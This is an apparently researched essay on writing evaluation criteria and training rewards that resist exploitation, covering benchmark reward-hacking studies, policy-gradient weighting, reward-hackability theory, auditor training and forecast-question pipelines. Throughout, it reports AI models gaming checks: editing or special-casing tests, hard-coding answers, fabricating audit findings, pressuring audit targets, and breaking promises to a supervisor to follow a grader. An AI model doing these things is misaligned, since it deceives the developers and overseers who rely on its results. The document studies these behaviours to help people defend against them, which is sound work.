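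Models that judge an agent's process can also misread it. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 episodes in which agents searched for the right file. It found that judges that saw the full record were systematically biased and may be rewarding steps that look relevant instead of steps that helped.

Requiring more evidence before rejecting a pass can reduce false accusations of cheating. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) traces where each value in an answer came from. Before a judging model rejects a value that the agent never computed, it has to check whether the task required a computation at all. The run counts as clean unless a majority of the judge's three votes go against it. These rules will miss some cheating. Only 19 of 84 passes cleared all four of the paper's checks, but one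 check requires consistent results over five runs, which a model can fail without cheating.

Taken together, this evidence favours banning particular shortcuts and otherwise leaving the method open. For a coding benchmark, the rule could be:

"The model may use any method except looking up the official solution, changing the tests or the scoring program, or claiming work it did not do. A reviewer who rejects a passing result must say which of these the model did and at which step."

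If the author only wants a working product and can check it thoroughly, even the ban on looking up the solution may be unnecessary.

### Tests that contradict the task

An ordinary pass often doesn't show whether a model exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that no correct solution can pass. One version changes a single expected value, so that a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. The other version requires two incompatible results. Models are instructed to follow the description, so nearly every pass violates the instructions.

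GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one value was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where a model can pass honestly. Some passes may also reflect confusion. Claude Opus 4.1 defended one by saying that the code had to remain compatible with older versions, and the researchers could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

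The researchers also compared four sets of instructions on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. All four prohibited changing the tests. The strictest also told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not tailor its code to pass. GPT-5 passed 92% of the tasks under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest, but o3 still passed 33% under the strictest. On the longer SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's pass rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Such instructions take almost no effort to add, but an author can't rely on them alone.

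Letting models flag a SWE-bench task for a person and end the run helped more. GPT-5's rate of passing tests without doing the task fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. An author who adds this option has to decide how to score it. If a correct report of a faulty test counts as a failure, the model loses marks for following its instructions.

Hiding the tests reduced violations almost to zero, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

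### Visible tests and hidden tests

A developer can also show a model some tests and keep others hidden for the final score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test checks one feature. The hidden tests combine those features without adding requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

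Models passed nearly all the visible tests, but some did far worse on the hidden ones. In one run, a model that was supposed to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

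Deliberate exploits like this were rare. A more typical failure was a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, but much of it looks more like incomplete work. This may explain why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, while stronger models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. SpecBench results depend heavily on whether a model can build a complete system, while ImpossibleBench tests what a model does when the tests conflict with its instructions.

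The gap also tended to grow with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it was about 27 percentage points larger for each tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. When models were also shown tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

Hidden tests may be less useful for small problems. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that on a set of programming problems, a judging model was very good at catching clear cases of reward hacking, and hidden tests added little. Judging models miss more violations in larger projects. In ImpossibleBench, they detected 86% to 89% of violations on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

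### Checking a repair

Blocking a known exploit can leave the same answer available somewhere else. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the official fix from the version history and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a copy of a hidden test remained in the environment, and a model read it in one of seven new attempts. They found the copy only because they ran the models again.

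Patching a test can also block honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues used the same model to attack and patch benchmarks. For tasks about writing fast programs for graphics chips, they checked each patch by running a reference solution. One patch banned a legitimate way of including compiled code, and this check missed the mistake because the reference solution didn't use that method. On other tasks, they had a model attempt an honest solution after each patch, which is more likely to reveal such mistakes.

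Luo and colleagues also repaired a task that asked for a digital description of an industrial robot, after three models had copied a description from the internet. Each model then made three new attempts with internet access blocked. Only one of the nine attempts passed. In that attempt, Fable 5 worked out the robot's joints from the shapes of its parts. If all nine had failed, the results would not have shown whether the task was still possible.

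## Writing rewards for training

A loophole that models rarely use does little harm to a benchmark, but training can reinforce its use until it dominates the model's behavior. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in its tests once every 200 attempts. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with one attempt each, the flaw would produce two or three false passes and add about half a percentage point to the score.

### How a rare exploit spreads

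Suppose a developer uses the same tests as a reward and has the model attempt each problem 64 times. The chance that none of the 64 attempts uses the exploit is 0.995⁶⁴, or about 73%, so the exploit appears at least once on about 27% of problems.

If the exploiting attempt scores 1 on such a problem and the other 63 attempts score 0, the group's average is about 0.016 and its standard deviation about 0.124. Each attempt's weight, or advantage, is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is about +7.9 for the exploiting attempt and about −0.13 for each of the others.

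The weight depends on how many other attempts succeed. If k of n attempts score 1, each of them gets a weight of √((n − k) ÷ k). With 64 attempts, a lone success gets 7.9, eight successes get 2.6 each and 32 successes get 1 each. An exploit therefore has the most influence on problems that the model can't yet solve honestly. On easy problems, it gets the same weight as an honest solution, and honest solutions are far more common.

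A weight of 7.9 applies to only one attempt in 64. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each training batch strengthens a behaviour in proportion to the share of attempts that show it, multiplied by their average advantage. For one exploit in 64 attempts, that product is about 0.12. The average over all problems, including those where the exploit doesn't appear, is about 0.04. If the exploit spreads to one attempt in ten and everything else still fails, the average is about 0.29, roughly eight times as large. The exploit spreads slowly at first and then faster, so a developer who checks only the early part of a run may see nothing unusual.

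The same report found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours became much more or less common during training. Predictions improved when the researchers combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. A developer can estimate both from a sample of attempts before training, but the sample has to be large. An exploit that occurs on average once in 200 attempts has a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 600.

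Training can also strengthen behaviour that earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each action's quality. Each action also had a second trait, which was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

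The Price equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, predicts this. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, the weights take the place of reproductive success. Rewarding correct answers may therefore also make answers longer, if the model's correct answers happen to be longer than its wrong ones.

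### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is almost never possible, in the strict sense, to write a reward that is simpler than the real goal but still safe to maximise.

Their definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under the true reward, and J₂(π) the total it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are **hackable** if there are policies π and π′ such that

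J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

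That second result holds only while the robot makes fixed choices. Once it can also act at random, the omission matters:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Always clean the attic, and the bedroom half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and leaves the house dirtier.

The theorem generalises this to any set of available policies that includes at least one policy together with every small change to its probabilities. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all the available policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same reward. A proxy with the same ranking is as good as the true reward, but one that rewards every policy equally provides no training signal.

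The proof is easiest to follow when the robot can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one policy. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Suppose a third policy scores 60% of the way from the worst policy to the best under the true reward, but only 40% under the proxy. A coin toss between the best and worst policies scores 50% under both. The third policy is therefore better than the coin toss under the true reward and worse under the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. To avoid this contradiction, every policy must have the same percentage under both rewards, which means they rank all policies identically.

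The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, that every situation is reachable, and that the reward at each step depends only on the current situation and action. It assumes nothing about how actions change the environment. It still holds if the author considers only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only policies with almost no randomness. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists. It also doesn't strictly cover a neural network with a fixed number of parameters, which can't represent every small change to a policy, but that is a weak reason to trust a proxy.

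In practice, the theorem means that careful wording alone can't ensure that every increase in a simplified reward's score is an improvement. Skalse and colleagues add that this also applies to rewards for narrow tasks, which can always conflict with the designer's broader values.

A proxy can meet this definition without training ever finding a harmful policy. The definition covers any pair of policies, including ones that training would never reach, and cases where the proxy misses something good. For example, a dishwashing reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that does so. Skalse and colleagues report that hacking occurred in five of the nine settings where Pan and colleagues (2022) deliberately used imperfect rewards. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then collapsed while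 the proxy kept rising.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues and easier to apply. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict.

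Suppose human reviewers find that a coding model really solves 40% of a set of problems before training. Training raises its pass rate from 45% to 80%. If reviewers now find that it solves 35%, it has hacked the reward under this definition. If they find that it solves 50%, it hasn't, even though at least three in eight of its passes are for problems it didn't solve. A developer would want to know about those passes too, so comparing the model with its starting version isn't enough to show that the reward is sound, though it can show that training did harm.

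Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the available policies or how hard the training optimises the proxy, and checking the resulting model before deploying it. A developer can limit the optimisation by stopping the run when the pass rate and the reviewers' figure start to diverge.

### Programs, rubrics and preference models

A reward can come from a program, a judging model with a rubric, or a preference model. To build a preference model, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a model to predict their choices. The model's output is the reward, so no one writes the criterion down.

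| Kind of reward | Suits | Typical exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Answers that code can check, such as sums and working software | Reading the answer, or writing code for the test cases alone | Change the check and rescore saved attempts |
| Rubric with a judging model | Reports, advice and research | Claiming to have met a condition without doing so | Reword the condition, or ask for evidence |
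| Preference model | Qualities people recognise but can't define | Looking good to the people who compared the answers | Collect new comparisons and retrain the model |

A program is the most predictable of these and usually the cheapest to run millions of times, so it makes sense to use one where it can check what the author wants. But the kind of reward does not determine whether a model can exploit it. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot trained with a reward learned from human preferences. The robot placed itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. Based on their theorem, they expect such learned rewards to be "almost certainly hackable".

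**Training a model to audit other models.** In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Anthropic researchers Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and find undesirable behaviour. They first used a judging model to reward it according to how concerning its findings were. Then they tried a yes-or-no reward, using target models whose instructions gave them a hidden behaviour.

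The auditor learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. The researchers sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that the first reward had produced pressured confessions and failed audits, and the second had produced aggressive, manipulative questioning. Both rewards gave the auditor a reason to find something wrong, and it could do so faster by pressuring the target than by investigating carefully.

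Two changes helped. The researchers had the judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, instead of scoring a single investigation. They also included targets with no planted behaviour, which made up half of the best version's training. Without these harmless targets, the auditor raised too many false alarms, because an auditor loses no reward by always reporting a problem if every target has a planted behaviour.

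After these changes, the small auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The small auditor's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the researchers had not rewarded realism separately. Its score for avoiding false alarms on harmless targets stayed above 99%.

A comparison is harder to inflate than a score because the judge weighs an alarming story against a better-supported account of the same target. It can still be exploited. If both reports exaggerate, the judge has to prefer one, and training will make that one more likely.

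An author who wants to keep a rubric can build the same ideas into it:

"Award 2 points if the report describes the planted behaviour and quotes answers from the target that show it. Award 1 point if it describes the behaviour without such quotations. If the target has no planted behaviour, award 2 points for reporting none. Award 0 in every other case."

The judging model should check the quotations against the transcript, since the auditor could invent them.

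**Changing a rubric during training.** Developers can also revise a rubric during a run by reading the highest-scoring attempts and rewording any condition the model met without doing the work. They should repeat this as training continues, because a judge that works well on attempts from the first day may fail on those from the tenth.

A model may keep exploiting a loophole after the rubric is corrected. When all attempts at a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, so training discourages the exploit only on problems where some other attempt earns a reward. If the exploit has already become common, returning to a copy of the model saved before it spread may work better than continuing to train with the corrected rubric.

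**Penalising exploits.** An alternative is to give detected exploits a negative score. A lone attempt that scores −1 among 63 zeros gets a weight of −7.9, so the penalty works even on problems the model can't solve. If a monitoring program catches nine in ten of the exploits in the earlier example, undetected exploits occur once in 2,000 attempts and appear on about 3% of problems instead of 27%. But only undetected exploits can earn a reward, so training favours the kinds that the monitor misses.

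*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called GRAFT. When a monitor detects an exploit, the training update changes only a designated set of the model's parameters. The developer removes those parameters after training, which is meant to remove what the model learned from the exploits. In the paper's experiments, this prevented exploits, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so a developer of a large model would have to repeat them before relying on the method.

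### What models learn from flawed rewards

Several studies suggest that models trained on a flawed reward can learn something more general than a single trick, so developers may not be able to fix them just by removing that trick.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a different loophole. In one, the model could tamper with the reward, and in another, it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, though nobody told them to look for any.

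*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies as showing that training on overt reward hacking makes models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. One is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025), which Hu and colleagues cite as a source on research sabotage. A model that learns to fake a test result may therefore become less trustworthy in work unrelated to tests.

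**Telling the model that the exploit is allowed.** One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to permit the exploit during training. The instructions might say:

"This exercise only checks whether the tests pass. You may edit the tests or write code that works for them alone."

A model rewarded for cheating is also rewarded for ignoring its instructions, unless the instructions permit the cheating. This is the reason to permit behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the effect in terms of motives: the technique can help a model with good intentions score almost as well as one that cares only about reward, so training favours the second less strongly.

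Højmark and colleagues say that inoculation prompting partly reduces the spread of bad behaviour, but that models can still generalise in undesirable ways. The model also still learns the exploit, so a developer who wants working code has to remove or prevent it by other means. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A developer who permits an exploit in training should therefore test the model without the permission, on both ordinary tasks and tasks that resemble the training.

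**Testing whether a model follows its grader.** Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied what they call reward-seeking, where a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without any idea of a grader, is reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model can behave well while the grader rewards good behaviour.

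*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Such examples are hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a test, or may follow the grader without mentioning it. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewarded one style of Python code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Then they measured

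rate of style f when the grader rewards f − rate of style f when the grader rewards its opposite.

If the model followed the users, this gap would be negative. Giving the two parties opposite preferences matters because a model told only that the grader likes a style might assume users like it too.

They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whether the alternative was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, which makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

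The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Told the grader rewards finishing the task | Told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The 9% is more telling, because the model became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership did not. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

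To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a particular party, and tried to identify that party. The method worked on short Python tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one, but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

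The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by a researcher writing as vigji, reports that the same method did not reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 checkpoints also came from a run without safety training, so the o3 results don't show how the released model would behave.

**Why the training mix may matter.** The variety of the training may explain such differences. A habit such as editing a particular test file earns a reward in a few environments, while working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all of them. In a mathematical toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough.

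In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing claims about how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative. They also argue that finding the pressures behind misaligned traits is crucial to addressing their root cause.

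If varied training does favour reward-seeking, the common advice to add more training environments carries a risk. More environments make a model less dependent on the quirks of any one of them, but if their graders share a weakness, the model also gets more practice at exploiting it. A developer can vary the graders as well as the tasks, and include cases where following the instructions and satisfying an obvious grader require different actions, rewarding the model for following the instructions. These cases can't fully rule out reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the real grader rewards will pass them too.

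### Forecasts as rewards

Resolved forecast questions avoid some of these problems because real events determine the correct answer, and a model can't change the result of an election by writing persuasively. The Brier reward that Afifi and colleagues used is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting honest probabilities gives the highest reward on average.

The guarantee applies to the recorded outcome. Suppose an event has probability p, and the resolver, whether a person or a program, records the wrong answer for a share e of questions. The probability of a recorded yes is

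p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

and this is the forecast that earns the most. With 5% errors, the best forecast for a certain event is 95%, for a 90% event it is 86%, and for an impossible one it is 5%. A 50% forecast stays where it is. If about one resolution in twenty were wrong, roughly 106 of their 2,113 training questions would reward the wrong answer.

When the error rate e is known and the same everywhere, a reader can correct a model's forecast f by calculating (f − e) ÷ (1 − 2e). With an error rate of 5%, this turns 86% back into 90%. But error rates are seldom so uniform. Suppose a resolution source fails to confirm a fifth of the events that happen, but never confirms one that didn't. The best forecast is then 80% for a certain event and still 0% for an impossible one. A model that learns which sources behave this way will factor in the chance that the source won't confirm an event, which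 the traders in the North Korean missile market failed to do. This will increase the model's reward but make its forecasts less informative about whether the event itself will happen.

Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation can make a proper scoring rule improper, even if every resolution is correct. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 85% and 95%. Under the Brier reward, the higher forecast earns 0.02 more if the event happens and 0.18 less if it doesn't. The average difference is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0, as it should be, because both forecasts are equally far from the true probability.

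With group weights, however, the better of the two forecasts gets a weight of +1 and the worse gets −1, whatever the difference between their rewards. The higher forecast therefore gets an average weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, and training pushes the model towards certainty. A developer can avoid this by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

**Answers that leak into the questions.** A resolved question is a forecast only if the model doesn't already know the outcome. The reward can't distinguish a good forecast from a remembered answer, and the remembered answer usually scores higher. Information can leak in several ways:

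- The model's original training data may include news from after the event.
- A search may return a page that someone updated later, even if the page shows an earlier date.
- Someone may have written the question after reading about the outcome, and included details that nobody would otherwise have thought to ask about.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone writes 100 questions in 2025 on whether various events will happen by the end of 2027. By the middle of 2026, ten of the events have happened and those questions have resolved yes. The other 90 remain open because nobody can resolve them no until the deadline. If a developer collects every resolved question at that point, all the answers will be yes, and a model trained on them will learn to forecast yes.

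A rule for building the training set could say:

"The training set includes a question only if it opened after the model's training data ends and its original deadline has passed. The deadline rule applies even to questions that resolved early. Searches return only copies of pages saved before the forecast date. A person checks every disputed resolution before the question is used."

The last condition is better than dropping disputed questions, because surprising outcomes probably attract more disputes, and a model trained without those questions would learn to underestimate how often surprises happen. The first condition greatly reduces the number of usable questions, especially for a recent model. It affects long-range questions most, because a five-year forecast can't provide a reward until the model that made it is at least five years old.

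## Testing criteria before release

Authors can catch many of these faults by testing a criterion before anyone bets on it, reports a score from it or trains a model with it. The steps below run roughly from least to most effort.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Several people separately resolve imagined cases | Ambiguity, and clear wording that asks the wrong question |
| 2. A known correct answer must pass | False noes, including broken tests and wrong answer keys |
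| 3. An agent that does nothing must fail | False yeses that take no effort |
| 4. A paid adversary looks for a loophole | False yeses that take some ingenuity |
| 5. Someone resolves a random sample by hand | The resolver's mistakes, and how often errors remain |

An author who changes the criterion at any step should repeat the earlier steps, because closing a loophole can make the criterion reject good cases.

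### Readers and imagined cases

The author writes roughly ten cases, most of them borderline, and gives them to readers with the criterion but no explanation. For the market on whether Strategy would sell Bitcoin by 31 May, one case would be a sale on 30 May that the company disclosed in June. Each reader answers yes, no or unclear. If the readers disagree, the criterion is ambiguous. If they agree with each other but not with the author, the wording is clear but doesn't express what the author meant.

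A few readers can easily miss a problem. If a fifth of people would read a clause differently from everyone else, three readers will all give the same answer about half the time, and ten readers about 11% of the time.

Metaculus has volunteer moderators review each question before it opens, while its author can still change it freely. A contributor to the forum discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* reports that most vague questions need substantial editing during this review, and that many questions still resolve ambiguously. Testing the wording on specific cases may help, because a moderator who has thought of only one meaning will find the wording clear until they have to decide a case that a second meaning would resolve differently.

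### Known answers and agents that do nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers benchmarks where an AI system has to act and not just answer. A task is valid when a system can solve it if and only if the system has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. An outcome check is valid when it gives a pass if and only if the system solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assessed, seven had invalid tasks, seven had invalid outcome checks, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

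τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, shows why the distinction is useful. In 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that an agent built on GPT-4o managed. The check was right that the booking should stay as it was. But the task didn't require the agent to know the policy, or even to read the request.

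The benchmark's author could require a reply:

"The agent must tell the customer that the fare does not allow this change. No reply scores zero."

An agent that refuses every request would still pass, so the author should also report results for possible and impossible requests separately.

Other trivial agents catch other faults. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass a further 2% of the airline tasks by printing the whole database, because the check only looked for the right text somewhere in the reply. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task that asked for a copy of a program that compares software version numbers. The original was broken and always reported success. The grader compared the copy with the original, so a model earned full reward with a program that did the same. An agent that did nothing would presumably have failed this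 task, but one that gave a constant answer would have exposed the fault. Submitting a program that compared version numbers correctly would also have exposed the fault, because the grader would have rejected that program.

Benchmark developers now commonly run both controls. In *Anchor* (2026), the reference solution passed all 300 tasks and an agent that did nothing passed none. *CFAgentBench* (2026) reports the same result on 40 construction-finance tasks. Its developers also ran the reference solution five times to check that the grader gave consistent results.

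A perfect result on the known-answer test is weaker evidence than it looks if the tests were built around that answer. For example, the original programmers' repair for Pylint passes the benchmark's tests because it contains the function name the tests require. To find tests that are too strict, the author needs a second correct solution from someone who hasn't seen the first.

A reference solution also tests only the parts of the environment it uses. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a car rental tool in the AgentDojo benchmark that leaves the end time out of its records but includes it in the success message. A reference solution can run without revealing this fault if no later step depends on the end time. The researchers therefore built action sequences by hand to trigger such faults.

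The same control works for rubrics and human graders. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes scoring the official fix on the company's own rubric before relying on that rubric to judge other patches. METR applied a similar control to human graders by mixing already merged patches into those the maintainers reviewed.

For a forecast question, the known answer can be a past event. The North Korean missile contract could have been tested on an earlier launch by looking for a Defense Department statement that the missile had left North Korean airspace. Finding none would have been a warning. The equivalent of doing nothing is to imagine a future in which nothing relevant happens. If the question could still resolve yes, the criterion has a fault.

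Authors need to repeat these controls after release because the environment can change. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's web browser section had broken because real websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

Running a few capable models before release can reveal faults that both controls miss. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) reviewed the records of such runs and sent back any task where a model had found a shortcut or where several answers were reasonable. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which reports its own methods against the checklist, also used pilot runs to find shortcuts. It lists the lack of a human baseline as its main remaining gap.

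### Paying people to find faults

The adversary tries to meet the criterion without doing what the author intended. It can be another AI system for an AI benchmark, as BenchJack was, or any careful reader who is paid for each loophole they find in a forecast question.

There is little evidence on how well such bounties work. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety ran one for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 3,000 expert-level questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam results*, the organisers paid only the first person to report each major error, and they alone decided what qualified. They disqualified anyone who posted an error publicly. The bounty closed in March 2025, and the page doesn't give the number of errors found or paid for.

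Many doubtful answers remained. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, later found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, give or take 3.7 points (*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*). The benchmark's team then rechecked a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but even 18% is high for a benchmark that had been through two rounds of review and a bounty. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes another round of checking, almost a year after the bounty closed.

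This shows that a criterion can still be unsound after a bounty ends. The bounty may have helped, but nobody knows how many errors there would have been without it.

Prizes may also have contributed to the errors. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong answer key easily meets that condition. FutureHouse blames this incentive for the errors. Reviewers also didn't have to verify an answer's full reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes.

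A bounty on a market's wording has to compete with the market itself. A trader who could make $20,000 from a loophole has no reason to report it for $500, so the bounty should end before trading opens and before anyone knows how much money the market will attract. It also needs a resolution criterion of its own:

"We will pay $500 to the first person who describes a realistic case in which this rule gives an answer that conflicts with its stated purpose. Entries close seven days before trading opens. A judge who will not trade in this market decides which entries qualify and publishes the reasons."

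If nobody claims a bounty for finding faults in a rule, the author can't tell whether the rule is sound or nobody looked hard. The author can check by planting a few known faults in the draft. If the reviewers miss most of them, they have probably missed others too.

### FutureSearch's question pipeline

FutureSearch, which builds AI research and forecasting tools, has tried to automate writing and checking forecast questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its errors in unusual detail.

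They started with 2,500 short texts, of which 2,000 were news articles and 500 were explanations of company revenue forecasts. An AI agent with web access used each text to propose up to seven rough questions, and another agent added resolution criteria. This produced 14,073 drafts, which then went through three separate checks:

| Check | What the agent had to judge | Rating needed |
|---|---|---|
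| Quality | Would more research and better judgement improve a forecast? | "Great", the top of four ratings |
| Ambiguity | Are the terms, dates and thresholds defined, and would ten readers of the source agree? | "Great" |
| Resolvability | Does the source exist, can an agent open it, and what does it show now? | "Very certainly yes", meaning above 95% |

A fourth agent forecast each question. The researchers had planned to drop questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts.

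The questions covered events from mid-October to the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro resolved each one. Two had the same instructions and the third had different ones. They disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions yes and 1,058 no, and annulled five.

All five annulments came from the tiebreaker. The three Gemini agents would have annulled nothing, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criterion allowed the source. The design was also weak, because a question that needed annulment reached the tiebreaker only if those agents disagreed about its answer.

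An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand. The system had resolved four of them wrongly:

- One yes should have been a no, and one no should have been a yes.
- Two questions with a yes or no answer should have been annulled.

The expert found three questions that needed annulment, one of which the system had caught. In all three, the required data wasn't available. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. In the other two, which had passed the resolvability check, the permitted sources never published it.

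Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the system resolves 4.9% wrongly (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). These estimates are slightly above the observed rates of 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, which gives an average of (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) for k errors in n cases. If 3.9% is right, about 58 of the 1,499 questions needed annulment, but the system annulled five.

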